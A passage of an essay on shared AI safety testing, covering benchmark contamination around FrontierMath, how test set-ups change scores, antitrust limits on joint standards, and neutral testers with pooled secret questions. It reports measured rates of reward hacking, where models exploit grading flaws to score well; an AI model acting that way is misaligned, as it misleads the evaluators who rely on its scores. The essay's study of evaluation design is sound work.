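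Keeping test questions secret doesn't solve the problem if a developer being tested can see them. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI, the research organisation that built it, disclosed the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a striking result. Epoch AI kept some problems from OpenAI to check for cheating, and said OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the others. Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this promise, but outsiders could reasonably doubt the score, and a rival that hadn't seen the problems had good reason to feel disadvantaged.

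The third dispute is about how to run the test. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzles, with the standard software that ARC Prize uses to compare models. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a set-up that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information a model keeps in view. Both scores are correct, but ARC Prize treats the lower one as the fair comparison between models. The higher one shows what the model can do with better support.

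For a test of dangerous abilities, the higher score matters more, because a criminal can also use good software. If a standard required extra safeguards at 80%, a developer with scores like these could avoid them by testing with the common set-up instead of its own. An open protocol should therefore require tests with both the common set-up, to compare models, and the strongest available set-up, to decide whether a model is dangerous. Reporting the second result would expose the developer's methods only if the developer also had to publish the software.

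### What antitrust law permits

Antitrust law gives American developers another reason to be careful about joint testing. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors may generally write technical standards together, because courts weigh a standard's benefits against its harm to competition, but they can't use standards to exclude a rival unfairly. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled against a maker of steel electrical conduit that had packed a standards meeting with its supporters to keep plastic conduit out of an influential safety code. The AI equivalent would be developers of closed models voting for a test designed to keep open models off the market.

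The National Cooperative Research and Production Act limits antitrust damages against standards bodies that notify the government of their work. A successful plaintiff can generally recover only its actual losses, instead of three times that amount. To qualify, a body has to be open, balance different interests, allow appeals and decide by consensus. A body controlled by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might not meet these conditions, which gives SAFA's sponsors a legal reason to share control more widely. The Act doesn't cover the companies that take part in a standards body, so Holland & Knight describes the protection as only partial.

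Dario Amodei wrote in September 2026 that developers would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while asking for new regulation. He thought the combination sounded like "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

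Other officials were more encouraging but also saw little need for a waiver. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Two days after Amodei's essay, Sam Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for an exemption or a new law.

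Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) on 18 September, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and doesn't claim that the companies' safety concerns are false. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew the legal risk, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. Openly asking for permission can therefore increase a company's legal risk.

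The lawsuit concerns an alleged agreement about the pace of development. Such an agreement is easier to challenge than a common test. If developers agree only to run a test and publish the score, each can still decide when to release its model. An agreement that no company will release a model until all have passed looks much more like a restriction on output. A rule that requires more safeguards above a certain score falls in between, because it may delay products but has a clear safety purpose.

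The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission provided a model for exchanges of information in 2014, when they said that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks without raising antitrust concerns. This covered information such as the signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, but not prices, output or business plans. A warning about a new jailbreak fits this description well, but a rival's training schedule does not.

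Developers can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a specific plan. Mondaq recommends defining the plan narrowly and letting each company keep making its own decisions. A favourable answer wouldn't prevent consumers or competitors from suing, but it would make joint testing less risky. The case for a general exemption therefore looks weak if developers want only common tests, though it is stronger if they want to agree on delays.

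### Ways to reduce exposure

A neutral tester can examine every company's models without showing the details to rivals. Using one would also save work, since nine companies would need nine tests instead of the 72 that Musk's proposal implies. Gray Swan, a start-up, already tests many developers' models and publishes the results. In its test of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so 0.8% of the time, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8% of the time. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that Gray Swan funds its own public tests and controls its conclusions.

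Gray Swan has also developed safety tests with Nvidia, a possible conflict of interest, although Nvidia's models were among the worst in the published results. Developers can also refuse to give a neutral tester early access. In September 2026, Anthropic chose not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute before release, the first time this had happened with a major model, according to Fladgate. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #190* notes that the institute had regained access by October. The episode still shows that, without legal backing, even a government tester with a good reputation depends on a developer's consent.

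Each developer could contribute a share of the questions to a pool held by the neutral tester, which would keep them secret from the other developers. With six equal contributors, each would know only a sixth of the questions. The tester could compare each model's results on its own developer's questions with its results on the rest. An unusual gap would suggest that the developer had specially prepared its model for the questions it contributed. This arrangement would have avoided much of the trouble over FrontierMath, where a single developer had seen most of the problems.

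Pass-fail reporting may attract developers that would refuse to publish an exact score, as the theory of certification suggests, but it gives the public less information. The tester could announce a pass or fail at release, along with the set-up it used, and publish the exact score and methods six months later, when sensitive details would be less useful to rivals. It should disclose any urgent danger sooner. For embedded evaluators, a fixed delay would also be better than giving the company a right to approve the report, because the delay eventually ends.

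Shared funding helps most when the main expense is writing the test. In the earlier example, a test costs each developer 10 and saves every developer 4. Suppose 7 of the 10 goes to writing the test and 3 to running it. Once the test is published, every developer gains by running it, because running it costs 3 and saves that developer 4. If all six run it, each gains 21 before the cost of writing. Even a developer that paid the whole 7 would gain 14, though each would prefer that another company pay. With a common fund, they could split the cost of writing for little more than 1 each.

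This works only if running the test reveals little to rivals. If exposure costs a developer more than 1, running a published test costs it more than the 4 it gains, so it again has a reason to free-ride. Any arrangement that pays for the tests therefore also has to protect the results. The share of a real safety test's cost that goes into writing it is unknown, and may be small if evaluators have to adapt their elicitation to each new model.
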